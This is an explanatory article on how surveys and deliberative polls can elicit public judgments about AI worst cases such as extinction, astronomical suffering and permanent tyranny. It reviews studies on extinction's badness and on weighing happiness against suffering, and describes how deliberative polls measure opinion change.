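# Deliberative polls and public-input processes for eliciting worst-case priorities for AI

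## What worst-case priorities are and how the public can be asked about them

Worst-case priorities are judgments about which very bad outcomes would be worst and which of them people should try hardest to prevent. For artificial intelligence, these outcomes include human extinction, a catastrophe from which humanity recovers, suffering on a vast scale, and survival in terrible conditions that last. Governments and AI companies have begun to ask the public how AI should behave and which of its risks matter, through surveys, deliberative polls, citizens' assemblies and online voting. Few people have ever had to rank a permanent dictatorship against extinction, so their answers depend a lot on what information they get first, whether they talk to one another, and exactly what they are asked.

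### The outcomes

Extinction is the easiest of these to define. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) adds that the extinction has to be premature, since humanity will die out at some point anyway, and that it has to leave no comparable successors, since evolving into another species need not be a disaster. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and two colleagues tested the hypothesis that no AI scenario is conclusively an extinction threat, and they could not quite rule out such a scenario. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 percent lethality, and that AI could help spread it around the world quickly. The main difficulty would be reaching communities that shut themselves off.

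The same article describes a near-extinction followed by recovery. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Greaves also considers a war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, which some people would find nearly as bad as extinction. A poll question about near-extinction therefore has to say that humanity recovers, or the pollster won't know which aftermath respondents imagined. The case is worth including because the answers can show what people think extinction destroys. Some people find extinction uniquely bad, judging the step from 800,000 survivors to none worse than the whole fall from eight billion to 800,000. The death toll can't be their reason, but the loss of all later generations might be.

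*S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) defines suffering risks, or s-risks, as events that would bring about suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. The victims need not be human. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes a scenario in which billions or even trillions of sentient AI systems work without relief because society wrongly believes they feel nothing. Whether this could happen is an open question. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) relays the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's argument that consciousness is not enough for suffering, because a system must also have a model of itself and negative feelings. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median forecast was that digital minds, if created, would take ten years from the first one to match a trillion humans in total capacity for welfare.

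Dystopian survival is close to what Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, calls an unrecoverable dystopia, a world where civilisation survives, but in a terrible form it cannot escape. The usual AI example is an oppressive government that makes itself permanent. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how autonomous weapons could give one person control of whole armies, surveillance could make it impossible to organise resistance, and AI systems, which do not die, could help keep a regime in place for millennia.

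The boundaries between these categories are unclear. A permanent tyranny might involve astronomical suffering, or it might be grim but not on that scale. Baumann points out that a thriving civilisation could run on computer processes that suffer and still keep its full potential. That would be an s-risk but, on one reading, not an existential catastrophe. So a questionnaire has to state who suffers, how badly and for how long.

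Existing surveys often group different worst cases together. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts a 2023 survey in which researchers asked AI scientists for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, but nobody can tell how much of either figure was for extinction alone. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, an anonymous survey in several rounds with feedback between them, with 272 AI experts. The top level of their severity scale, "catastrophic", began at a million deaths, so a very bad pandemic, near-extinction and extinction would all get the same score. The scale's ten areas of harm also left out harm to AI systems, and experts who tried to rate risks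 to AI welfare by adapting the human-rights column found it difficult.

### Likelihood, badness and priority

How likely an outcome is, how bad it would be, and how much effort should go into preventing it are separate judgments. People often mix them when they talk about risk, and an answer to "Which AI risk worries you most?" could reflect any of them. In May 2023, many leading AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). A signatory might have thought extinction quite likely, or very unlikely but so terrible that it deserved the effort anyway. The EU's AI Act deliberately combines the first two judgments by defining risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). This definition suits a regulator,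 who needs one quantity to act on, but not someone trying to find out what people value.

Some researchers keep the parts separate. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), participants in Germany and China rated how likely a scenario was within the next decade, then how much personal risk it would carry if it came true. Saeri and colleagues had experts rate the severity of risks and each pick the three that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern and twentieth for severity. The rankings may differ because experts rated severity only in their own fields but could pick concerns from the whole list, or because they cared about something the severity scale left out.

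Mixing judgments of badness and likelihood can hide how much people agree. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate dystopian survival at 60 on a scale where extinction is 100. They agree about how bad these outcomes would be and disagree only about how likely they are.

| | Chance of extinction | Chance of dystopian survival | Extinction, chance × badness | Dystopian survival, chance × badness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
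| Ana | 2% | 1% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 0.5% | 4% | 0.5 | 2.4 |

Ana and Ben both think extinction is worse than dystopia, but Ana would work on extinction first and Ben would start with dystopia. A pollster who asked only about their priorities would wrongly report that their values differ.

The ISO 31000 standard for risk management also advises multiplying likelihood by impact, according to Saeri and colleagues. But how much effort a risk deserves also depends on what the effort would achieve. Suppose Carla shares all of Ana's numbers and has one budget to spend. Carla thinks the money would either cut the chance of extinction by a tenth, from 2% to 1.8%, or halve the chance of dystopia, from 1% to 0.5%. The first option removes 0.2 points of expected badness (0.2% of 100) and the second removes 0.3 (0.5% of 60), so Carla spends the money on dystopia. Researchers can survey people's views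 on what effort would achieve by asking for each probability twice. Saeri and colleagues did so, first assuming business as usual and then assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, and the estimated chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years fell from 21.5% to 12%.

Judgments about how bad an outcome is depend on values, so facts about AI won't settle all of the disagreement. If the goodness of a future is the sum of all the welfare in it, early extinction is an enormous loss because it prevents so many good lives. Greaves notes that the badness of extinction is much less clear on "person-affecting" views, which tie the value of an outcome to how it affects particular people, and that extinction may not be bad at all on views that give very strong priority to reducing suffering.

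Baumann, drawing on the researcher David Althaus, uses two ratios to separate a person's values from their forecasts. *N* is the number of units of happiness the person thinks it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. *E* is the amount of suffering the person expects in the future, divided by the amount of happiness. The larger *N* × *E* is, the stronger the case for working on s-risks over extinction, and above 1, the expected suffering outweighs the expected happiness by that person's values. For example, someone with an *N* of 10 who expects 50 units of happiness for each unit of suffering gets 0.2. Someone with the same *N* who expects only 5 units of happiness for each unit of suffering gets 2, and may well think that preventing extinction should not come first.

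### Ways of asking

A one-shot survey is a questionnaire that people answer once, without briefing or discussion. It is cheap and can reach many people. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated AI scenarios from a set of 71 on likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. But according to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the public has little reason to confront trade-offs or spend time getting informed, a problem social scientists call rational ignorance. Respondents asked about a subject like s-risks may never have thought about it before.

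A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people, then asks them the same questions again after a balanced briefing, small-group discussion and a chance to question experts. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in 1988, and by Stanford University's count organisers have run more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. Participants don't have to agree, and the poll records their individual answers before and after deliberation.

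Members of a citizens' assembly are also chosen by lottery, but they have to produce recommendations together. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reviewed close to 300 such processes in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, which advises at least four full days of in-person meetings. It describes the format as well suited to value dilemmas, trade-offs and long-term issues, and worst-case priorities fit that description. A joint recommendation can include reasons and conditions that a percentage can't, but it can also hide strong disagreement among a minority of members.

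Online public input ranges from open calls for comments to platforms such as Polis, where participants write short statements and vote on each other's. Organisers can look for statements that score high on group-aware consensus, which requires that every opinion group tends to agree. Unless the organisers recruit a sample, the participants are whoever heard about the exercise and cared enough to join, and this self-selection can affect the results a lot. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey of AI scientists. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the scientists, though *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that the wording, answer format and date also differed.

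| | Who takes part | What they learn | Whether they talk | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot survey | A sample of the population, often large | Only what is in the question | No | Percentages from one moment |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often a few hundred people | Balanced briefing materials and answers from competing experts | Yes, in small groups with moderators | Individual answers before and after |
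| Citizens' assembly | Residents who win a place by lottery | Evidence and expertise over several days, with the right to request more | Yes, at length, in search of common ground | Joint recommendations |
| Online public input | Volunteers, or a sample that the organisers recruit | Usually little beyond other people's statements | Mostly no; on Polis they vote on statements | Statements with their levels of support, overall and by group |

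### Who could use the results

Anthropic trains its models on a constitution, a written list of principles, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Public judgments could inform the highest-stakes parts of these documents, such as how readily a model should refuse work that might help someone entrench themselves in power, or how seriously it should take the possibility that AI systems suffer.

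Companies also set limits on risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that under the EU's code of practice for the most capable models, developers have to fix their criteria for acceptable risk in advance and should release a model only when every systemic risk meets them. The developers choose the criteria themselves, although the risks fall largely on other people. Governments that set their own limits also have to choose criteria. Saeri and colleagues observe that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, and their experts put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of 24 AI risks under business as usual. Such a threshold doesn't settle how to weigh a small chance of extinction against a larger chance of permanent tyranny, and technical experts have no special authority on that question.

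*Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, an essay from an advocacy group called the Center for Reducing Suffering, uses surveys to argue that truly representative institutions would put preventing vast miserable populations ahead of creating vast happy ones. It adds that democratic backing would not make this priority right. The quality of the survey answers limits how strong the argument can be.

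### What "better informed" means

The case for deliberation is that it leaves people better informed. Five tests make that claim checkable.

1. Factual knowledge: participants get more questions right where there is a right answer, such as roughly how many people would survive a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent. Knowledge may well affect these judgments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe, though perhaps worried people simply read more about it.
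2. Consistency between answers: someone who ranks extinction below dystopia, and dystopia below near-extinction, should not then rank near-extinction below extinction. Priorities should also follow from a person's own odds and badness ratings, or the person should be able to say what else came into it.
3. Sensitivity to the numbers involved: answers move when a relevant number moves, say from a million suffering minds to a billion. Which numbers are relevant depends on a person's ethics. Someone who cares only about people now alive can ignore the size of future populations, but not how many of the living would die.
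4. Stability over time and wording: the answer is much the same a month later, or when the question gives the number of survivors and not the number of deaths, unless the person has met a new reason in the meantime.
5. Ability to state the opposing case: a participant who puts extinction first can explain why others think endless suffering is worse, in terms those others would accept.

People can pass all five tests and still rank the outcomes differently. The tests concern how someone holds a view, and passing them doesn't require believing that extinction, or suffering, is the worst outcome.

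A change of opinion passes none of these tests. Stanford University's summary of past deliberative polls lists percentages before and after deliberation and presents the changes as the conclusions the public would reach if it were more informed and engaged. In its table for a 2011 poll in South Korea, agreement that unification with the North was "unnecessary" rose from 72% to 91%, while agreement that it would benefit the South rose from 48% to 73%. At least 64% of participants must therefore have agreed with both statements afterwards, against a minimum of 20% before. People can consistently think unification beneficial but unnecessary, but participants may also have been confused, or the table may contain an error. The percentages don't show which explanation is right, what participants knew, whether a different number would have changed their minds, or whether they could have argued the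 other side. A changed answer also counts against stability until somebody finds the reason for the change.

Participants may change their answers for bad reasons, such as a slanted briefing or a confident speaker who swayed the group. Saeri and colleagues kept their experts anonymous to one another partly because conformity and status influence people's answers. In a before-and-after table, a shift caused by conformity would look the same as one caused by learning. The measured change can also miss learning. A participant who ranked extinction worst on Friday and still does on Sunday adds nothing to it, even if by Sunday that person knows the facts and can make the best case for the other side.

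## What one-shot surveys find about extinction and suffering

Researchers have used one-shot surveys to ask how bad people think human extinction would be, and how much happiness they think it takes to make up for suffering, but have rarely combined the two subjects in one question. Small changes in wording also shift the answers a lot. This makes it hard to quote a single percentage, but the changes that shift the answers hint at what people hadn't considered.

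### Is extinction uniquely bad?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, first asked 183 Americans whether extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. Their mean rating of how strongly extinction needs to be prevented was 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports shares of 66% to 70% who think extinction would be bad in samples from the US and China. The 183 Americans also gave work on extinction risk somewhat higher priority for government funding than education, health care and social security, though their answers had no consequences for them.

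People might think extinction is bad because everybody alive would die, or because nobody would live afterwards. Schubert and colleagues separated these reasons by adapting a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) describes the original, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than that between peace and the smaller war, and expected most people to disagree. Schubert and colleagues changed "peace" to "no catastrophe" because peace sounds pleasant in its own right. They also left the cause of the catastrophe open, and lowered the smaller death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable.

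Participants ranked the outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then judged whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Choosing the second difference counts as finding extinction uniquely bad.

The researchers randomly gave 1,251 British and 855 American participants one of five versions:

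- Control: the three outcomes and nothing else.
- Animals: the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- Sterilisation: nobody dies, but 80% or 100% of people can no longer have children.
- Salience: the control version plus a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. Participants read that humanity could have a long future if it survives, even after a catastrophe that kills many people, and that it has no future if everyone dies.
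- Utopia: unless it goes extinct, humanity lives on for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression, if necessary after a period of recovery.

| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, UK | Found extinction uniquely bad, US |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% |
| Animals | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Salience | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% |

The control figures support Parfit's prediction. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the immediate deaths because they feel for the victims. That would explain why the share is higher for zebras and for a catastrophe that kills no one, but it can't be the whole explanation.

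 In the sterilisation version nobody dies, universal sterility would still end humanity within about a century, and even so 53% of the British and 71% of the American participants thought the bigger difference was between no catastrophe and 80% sterile. Perhaps they counted the people who would never have children, much as others had counted deaths. (The American sterilisation result was also not reliably different from the control result.)

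The salience version is the most useful for judging how much weight an unprompted answer deserves. Its reminder contained nothing new, since every adult knows that an extinct species has no future, yet the share roughly doubled in both countries. Many people who answered the control version can't have been thinking about the future at all. Different people answered each version, so the study didn't record anyone changing their mind. But random assignment makes the groups comparable, and the British gap suggests that at least a quarter of respondents would have answered differently if they had read the four extra sentences. Schubert and colleagues warn against treating the control answers as people's well-considered views.

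The answers people gave after the reminder aren't necessarily the well-considered ones. The reminder drew attention to one consideration, in bold type, and some participants may have taken it as a hint about what the researchers wanted to hear. A reminder of what the dying would go through might shift answers just as much in the other direction, but none of the five versions included one. Half of the British participants still didn't find extinction uniquely bad after reading about the long term, so forgetting about the future explains only some of the control answers.

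In the utopia version, participants learned that the future would be wonderful, that recovery was certain, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Each of these could have contributed to the jump from 50% to 77%. Still, people's expectations about the future do seem to matter. Among the 183 Americans, those who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse, with a fairly strong correlation of 0.51. This suggests that extinction should seem less bad to people who are told the future will be terrible. Testing that would have been more useful for worst-case priorities than the utopia version, but none of the five versions describes a long and miserable future.

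The procedure widens this gap because participants who didn't give the expected ranking were never asked the main question. They made up 17% of the British control group and 34% of the control group in a separate sample of Oxford students. Some of them had probably misread the task, but a person who thinks life after a catastrophe would be worse than no life at all would also give an unexpected ranking. Among the students, the share giving an unexpected ranking fell to 15% in the utopia version, where the survivors' descendants have splendid lives. The procedure may therefore have removed the people who would rank some kinds of survival below extinction.

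Of the students who were asked the question, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 77% in the utopia version. The researchers also used a newsletter and social media groups to recruit 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. In this group, the shares were 86% and 95%, and it was the only group in which most people found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgment may motivate people to work on preventing extinction, although people in such groups have also had more chances to read Parfit.

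### Weighing happiness against suffering

In Study 1a of *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people. Some are always extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, and the rest are always extremely unhappy, with experiences like torture. Participants gave the percentage who would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. The mean answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants gave the share of time that everyone would have to spend happy, and their mean answer was 75%.

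An answer of 75% does not necessarily show special concern about suffering, because respondents may think torture is more intense than falling in love. Someone who gives equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering would also answer 75% if they thought torture was three times as far from neutral as falling in love.

Study 1b tried to deal with this by giving 356 people a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. Each participant saw one combination. The last column of the table converts the mean answers into Baumann's *N*, the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. The conversion is rough because it treats the average answer as one person's.

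| Happy people are at | Unhappy people are at | Mean share who must be happy | Implied *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −100 | 72% | 2.6 |
| +1 | −1 | 65% | 1.8 |
| +1 | −100 | 82% | 0.05 |
| +100 | −1 | 62% | about 160 |

No single set of values fits these numbers. In a world of 100 people with mild happiness and extreme suffering, the 82 happy people add up to +82 and the 18 unhappy people to −1,800, so anybody who gives suffering at least as much weight as happiness should think this world is dreadful. Breaking even would take 99% happy people. Participants may well have refused, reasonably, to add up values on the scale. Their answers did move in the sensible direction when suffering got worse, as Caviola and colleagues point out, but making it a hundred times worse moved the mean by only 10 to 17 points. This question format is therefore poorly suited to studying s-risks, because extreme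 intensity is a large part of what people fear about them and it barely affects the answers.

Study 1c tested the objection about torture more directly. Its 278 participants read that the happy and unhappy experiences were mild and equal in intensity, so that anyone who had an hour of each would call the two hours neutral overall. On average, participants still said that 62% of people had to be happy, or about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. The result was the same among participants who said they had really assumed equal intensity.

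The objection explains some of the asymmetry, but apparently not all of it. The most common answer in Study 1c was 51%, which is what somebody who weighs happiness and suffering equally should say. 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, compared with 20% for the mild combination in Study 1b, where participants were not told that the intensities were equal. Caviola and colleagues reasonably chose mild experiences because they thought these would make equal intensities easier to imagine, but the objection still applies to torture and similar suffering. The 75% figure is therefore weak evidence about how people weigh extreme suffering, and the firmer evidence from Study 1c concerns mild feelings, which hardly matter to a discussion of worst cases.

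In Studies 2a and 2b, participants rated how much better or worse a world would become if it gained one extremely happy or one extremely unhappy person. They thought the happy person improved the world about as much as the unhappy person worsened it, whether it started out empty or with ten billion people. Unlike in the earlier results, they gave suffering no extra weight. Because people value adding a happy person, they have a reason to regret the generations who would never live if humanity went extinct.

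Caviola and colleagues suggest that judging a whole world may prompt different thoughts from judging a change to it. In *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, commissioned by The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, the ethicist and welfare economist Stijn Bruers (2025) notes that the paper leaves another explanation for the apparent contradiction unaddressed. According to details quoted by Reinstein, of The Unjournal, participants were asked when a world would be "overall positive", but not when it would be overall negative. People might want a clear margin before calling a world either one. If they required 62% happy people to call it positive and 62% unhappy people to call it negative, they would be treating happiness and suffering alike. A survey could easily test this by giving half of its sample the reversed question.

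### Larger and smaller populations

The severity of an s-risk also depends on how many beings suffer, so it matters whether people care about that number. In Study 3a, 789 participants compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years and differed only in size, with one ten times as large as the other. They rated which they would prefer to come into existence, from 1 (strong preference for the smaller) to 7 (strong preference for the larger). Some participants compared happy civilisations and others compared unhappy ones. All of them then compared civilisations whose inhabitants had exactly neutral lives.

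| Inhabitants | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Respondents' preference for larger happy populations weakens as the numbers grow, and at a billion they slightly prefer the smaller population. But their aversion to larger unhappy populations gets stronger. Caviola and colleagues call this pattern "asymmetric scope sensitivity".

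An essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering builds on this result. It argues that if people want more happy lives only up to a point, but mind each additional miserable life more than the last, then at the scale of space colonisation they should care far more about preventing vast misery than about creating vast happiness. The essay compares this with a view some philosophers have explored, on which each further happy life adds less value than the one before, while each further miserable life is as bad as the last. It acknowledges that no participant judged populations near astronomical size, and that worries about overpopulation may have influenced some answers.

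Those worries may account for more of the result than the essay acknowledges. Ratings for neutral populations also fall, by 1.17 points between the smallest and the largest pair, which suggests that people dislike very large populations whatever the inhabitants' lives are like. Ratings for unhappy populations fall by only 0.72 points, so relative to the neutral ratings, the aversion to larger unhappy populations shrinks from 1.61 points to 1.16. The comparison is imperfect because ratings that start near the bottom of the scale have less room to fall, but the trend that the essay extends to trillions of beings could come from a general dislike of large populations. The other half of the result is better supported. At every size, misery shifts ratings much further from neutral than happiness does, and Caviola and colleagues still found the preference for smaller unhappy populations stronger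 after controlling for the neutral ratings.

Study 3a also leaves a gap in the argument because it only compares preventing a miserable civilisation with creating a happy one. Preventing s-risks is usually weighed against preventing extinction, and extinction would also kill everybody now alive.

Participants in Study 3b may not have understood the quantities they were comparing. The 825 participants compared, for example, 4,000 people at −60 with 6,000 at −40, both of which total −240,000. They preferred the larger, less miserable population, and when the populations were happy, they preferred the smaller, happier one. Afterwards, only 47% recognised that the two totals were equal. When Caviola and colleagues asked for the total in the unhappy case, about a quarter calculated it correctly, and more than a third repeated the figure for one person. Still, excluding everyone who made a mistake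 didn't change the pattern of preferences. Preferring 6,000 people at −40 isn't necessarily an error, since a person may think that the most intense suffering matters most.

### The smaller surveys

Several smaller or less careful surveys seem to show more concern about suffering. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) has the largest sample, the first 14,866 people to take an online survey accompanying Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. According to Center for Reducing Suffering, roughly a third of them chose minimising suffering as what a future civilisation should strive for, more than chose any other aim, though about two thirds chose something else. Anyone could take the survey, and most people who did were presumably already interested in the book or the subject, so the sample's size doesn't make it representative.

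Brian Tomasik paid online workers a dollar each in 2015 for Reducing Suffering's *A small Mechanical Turk survey on ethics and animal welfare*, and analysed 99 responses. In one question, a genie offers extra years of happy, youthful life in exchange for one minute of burning in gasoline. About 45% said they would refuse any number of years. Tomasik lists several reasons for caution. People may have distrusted the genie or expected to stay burned, and the answer options, which jumped from 15 years to a trillion trillion trillion, may have swayed them. The questions also always came in the same order. People's choices about their own lives may also differ from what they think is right for others.

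The Center for Reducing Suffering also cites a pilot study by Caviola and colleagues in which 172 people considered pushing a button to create a new world. On average, they wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one, compared with three in Study 1a. Pushing a button makes a person responsible for the suffering that follows, and Caviola and colleagues report that people generally set a higher bar for acting than for judging which outcome is better. They add that other wording changes may explain some of the difference. Their review of earlier research also describes a pilot with 14 participants, all of whom refused to give a stranger one minute of intense pain so that ten other people could each have a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All but one said that no number of people would be enough.

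These surveys point in the same direction as Caviola and colleagues' first studies, but they don't establish how much weight the public gives to suffering. The estimates range from 1.6 to 100, and even to a refusal to trade at all, which mostly shows how much the answer depends on the question asked.

### How far to trust the answers

Both of The Unjournal's evaluators thought the work on population ethics valuable. Bruers rated it highly, and the other, an anonymous economist, was moderately favourable (Bruers, Treich and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). The economist raised the more fundamental objections, arguing in *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025) that the studies lose validity by relying on a utilitarian framework, in which the value of a world depends on the happiness and suffering it contains. People who care about freedom, justice or achievement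 can't express that on a scale from −100 to +100. Several studies also dropped participants who wouldn't accept the assumptions, and some of them may have had good reasons.

In the passages Reinstein quotes, the economist also doubts that the answers mean very much. Nobody has ever had to choose between populations, and participants face no consequences for choosing carelessly, so their answers might reflect social norms or be close to random. Purely random answers would be unlikely to produce the orderly differences between versions, and according to the evaluation, this problem doesn't undermine comparisons between randomly assigned groups. It does undermine the baseline figures. The same applies to Schubert and colleagues' work, where the effect of the reminder is better established than the 23% baseline.

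The economist Reinstein also criticizes the reliance on averages. In Study 1c, the most common answer was 51%, while other respondents asked for far more happiness than the mean of 62%, so the mean can wrongly suggest a widely held view that suffering counts for somewhat more than happiness. Reinstein wants the researchers to report medians and the spread of answers, and to repeat the surveys with other wordings and in other countries.

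### The comparison nobody has made

No survey through 2026 appears to have asked people directly whether extinction would be worse than dystopian survival or mass suffering. Recent surveys come close. The one at the Harvard event on AI risk combined extinction with severe disempowerment. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers how likely it is that AI systems capable of suffering will exist by 2100, but included no comparison with extinction.

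Polls on AI and extinction are mostly about likelihood too. For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. From the answers, they estimate that 9% of the British public would mention AI. When the polling company YouGov included AI in a list of possible causes in 2023, about 17% picked it. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* takes its figure from a similar open question put to 300 people. Such polls measure how readily people think of AI as a threat, and someone could name AI first but still believe that some things are worse than extinction.

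The existing studies contain two indirect clues, which point in opposite directions. In Study 1a, participants in effect judged how bad a world must be before it would be better for it not to exist. On average, they set the threshold at about a quarter of its people suffering as if under torture, which suggests that many people would prefer no world to a sufficiently terrible one. But this isn't a judgment about ending the real world, because a hypothetical world that never exists involves no deaths or lost history. In Study 3a, participants also gave the ideal size for a civilisation whose members are all unhappy. The median was 100 rather than zero, and Caviola and colleagues wonder whether people want humanity to continue for reasons unrelated to welfare. Alternatively, zero may not have seemed like a permissible answer to a question about the size of a civilisation.

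### Which defects deliberation could mend

Information could correct problems that come from not knowing what the question involves. A worked example would show people how a total differs from an average, and a fuller scenario could specify whether humanity recovers, how intense the suffering is, and whether the genie keeps its promises. Information could also remind people of the long-term future. But it might change fewer opinions than hoped, since excluding the people who got the sums wrong did not change the preferences in Study 3b. It can also introduce bias. The salience reminder was in effect a very short briefing and moved the British result by 27 percentage points, so whoever decides which considerations go into longer briefing materials has a great deal of influence over the results.

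Other defects arise because respondents think alone and only for a moment. Somebody who accepts a world with 82 mildly contented people and 18 in the worst agony imaginable might reconsider if another participant asked them to defend it. In a discussion, people who picture only the victims and people who picture only the lost future could remind each other of what they forgot. People who reject the question can explain why, whereas in a survey they must choose a number or drop out. Researchers could also examine the reasons participants give, which would help them distinguish a principled refusal to trade any suffering for happiness from a suspicion about genies. All this assumes that participants challenge each other rather than follow the most confident speaker.

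Information and discussion would not fix a badly chosen sample. Tegmark's respondents selected themselves, and only 35% of Schubert and colleagues' British participants were women. Wording effects would also remain, since a well-briefed person may still want a margin before calling a world "overall positive". Researchers can address this by giving different people different wordings and comparing the answers. They also need to stop discarding unexpected rankings, report how answers are spread, and ask the missing question about extinction and dystopia. Even then, people will probably still disagree. One person would burn for a minute to gain five more years of life, while another would refuse for any number of years, and both may have understood the offer.

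## How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the chance to consider it properly. An ordinary poll records people's current opinions, including those they formed seconds before answering. Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive — It's Empirical*, describes good deliberation as people meeting as moral equals, exchanging reasons, looking at evidence and staying open to changing their minds.

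Most people rarely study a policy issue or weigh the arguments about it, partly because of what the economist Anthony Downs described in 1957 as rational ignorance. Suppose it takes twenty hours to understand a tax reform. A voter who spends that time will have a better opinion, but as one opinion among millions it will almost certainly not change the tax. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, point out that people have just as little reason to make the effort of weighing arguments. When people do talk about politics, they tend to talk to others who already agree with them. A deliberative poll gives them a better reason to make the effort, because each participant is one of a dozen or so people in a discussion and one of a few hundred whose opinions make up the result.

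### From the first questionnaire to the second

America in One Room is a good example of the full procedure. It brought 526 registered voters from around the United States to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019, and all but three stayed to the end.

The procedure starts with a random sample, which should prevent the self-selection that makes a survey like Tegmark's so hard to interpret. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the voters from a nationally representative panel and stratified the sample, trying to include different kinds of voters in the right proportions.

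Before they saw any materials, participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The proposals covered immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The organisers needed this first questionnaire, which is an ordinary poll, to tell which opinions participants had brought with them.

Participants then received briefing materials with the best arguments for and against each proposal. These materials should correct for ignorance and one-sided news. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan advisory committee checked them, since a briefing from one side would only replace one bias with another.

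The organisers randomly assigned people to discussion groups of about 13 so that they would hear views they seldom hear at home. Each group had a moderator, who tried to make sure that it covered the arguments on both sides and that quieter members spoke too. Moderators were trained not to reveal their own views, and more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. The groups never voted, not even by a show of hands, because Fishkin and colleagues wanted people to be able to try out an argument without committing to it in front of the others.

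A group of laypeople may share a mistake or lack a fact the briefing left out. So each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts who disagreed with one another, and could also send questions to neutral fact-checkers. Group discussions and expert sessions, each 90 minutes long, alternated throughout the weekend.

Just before leaving, participants confidentially filled in the same questionnaire again. Unlike a jury, they didn't have to reach a verdict, so nobody had to give in for the sake of agreement.

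A control group of 844 other voters from the same panel answered essentially the same questions at about the same times, but got no briefing and took part in no discussions. Their answers show how much opinion would have changed anyway, because of the news or because people had already answered the questions once.

### Estimating the effect

The usual estimate of a deliberative poll's effect is the change among participants minus the change in the control group:

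effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

For example, Democrats who took part in America in One Room rated their feelings towards Republicans on a "thermometer", where higher numbers are warmer. Their mean rating rose from 19.49 to 32.56, a change of +13.07. Among Democrats in the control group, it went from 21.75 to 21.06, a change of −0.69. The estimated effect is therefore 13.07 − (−0.69) = 13.76 points. If the control group's mean had instead fallen by 5 points because of a scandal that month, the same rise among participants would have implied an effect of 18.07 points.

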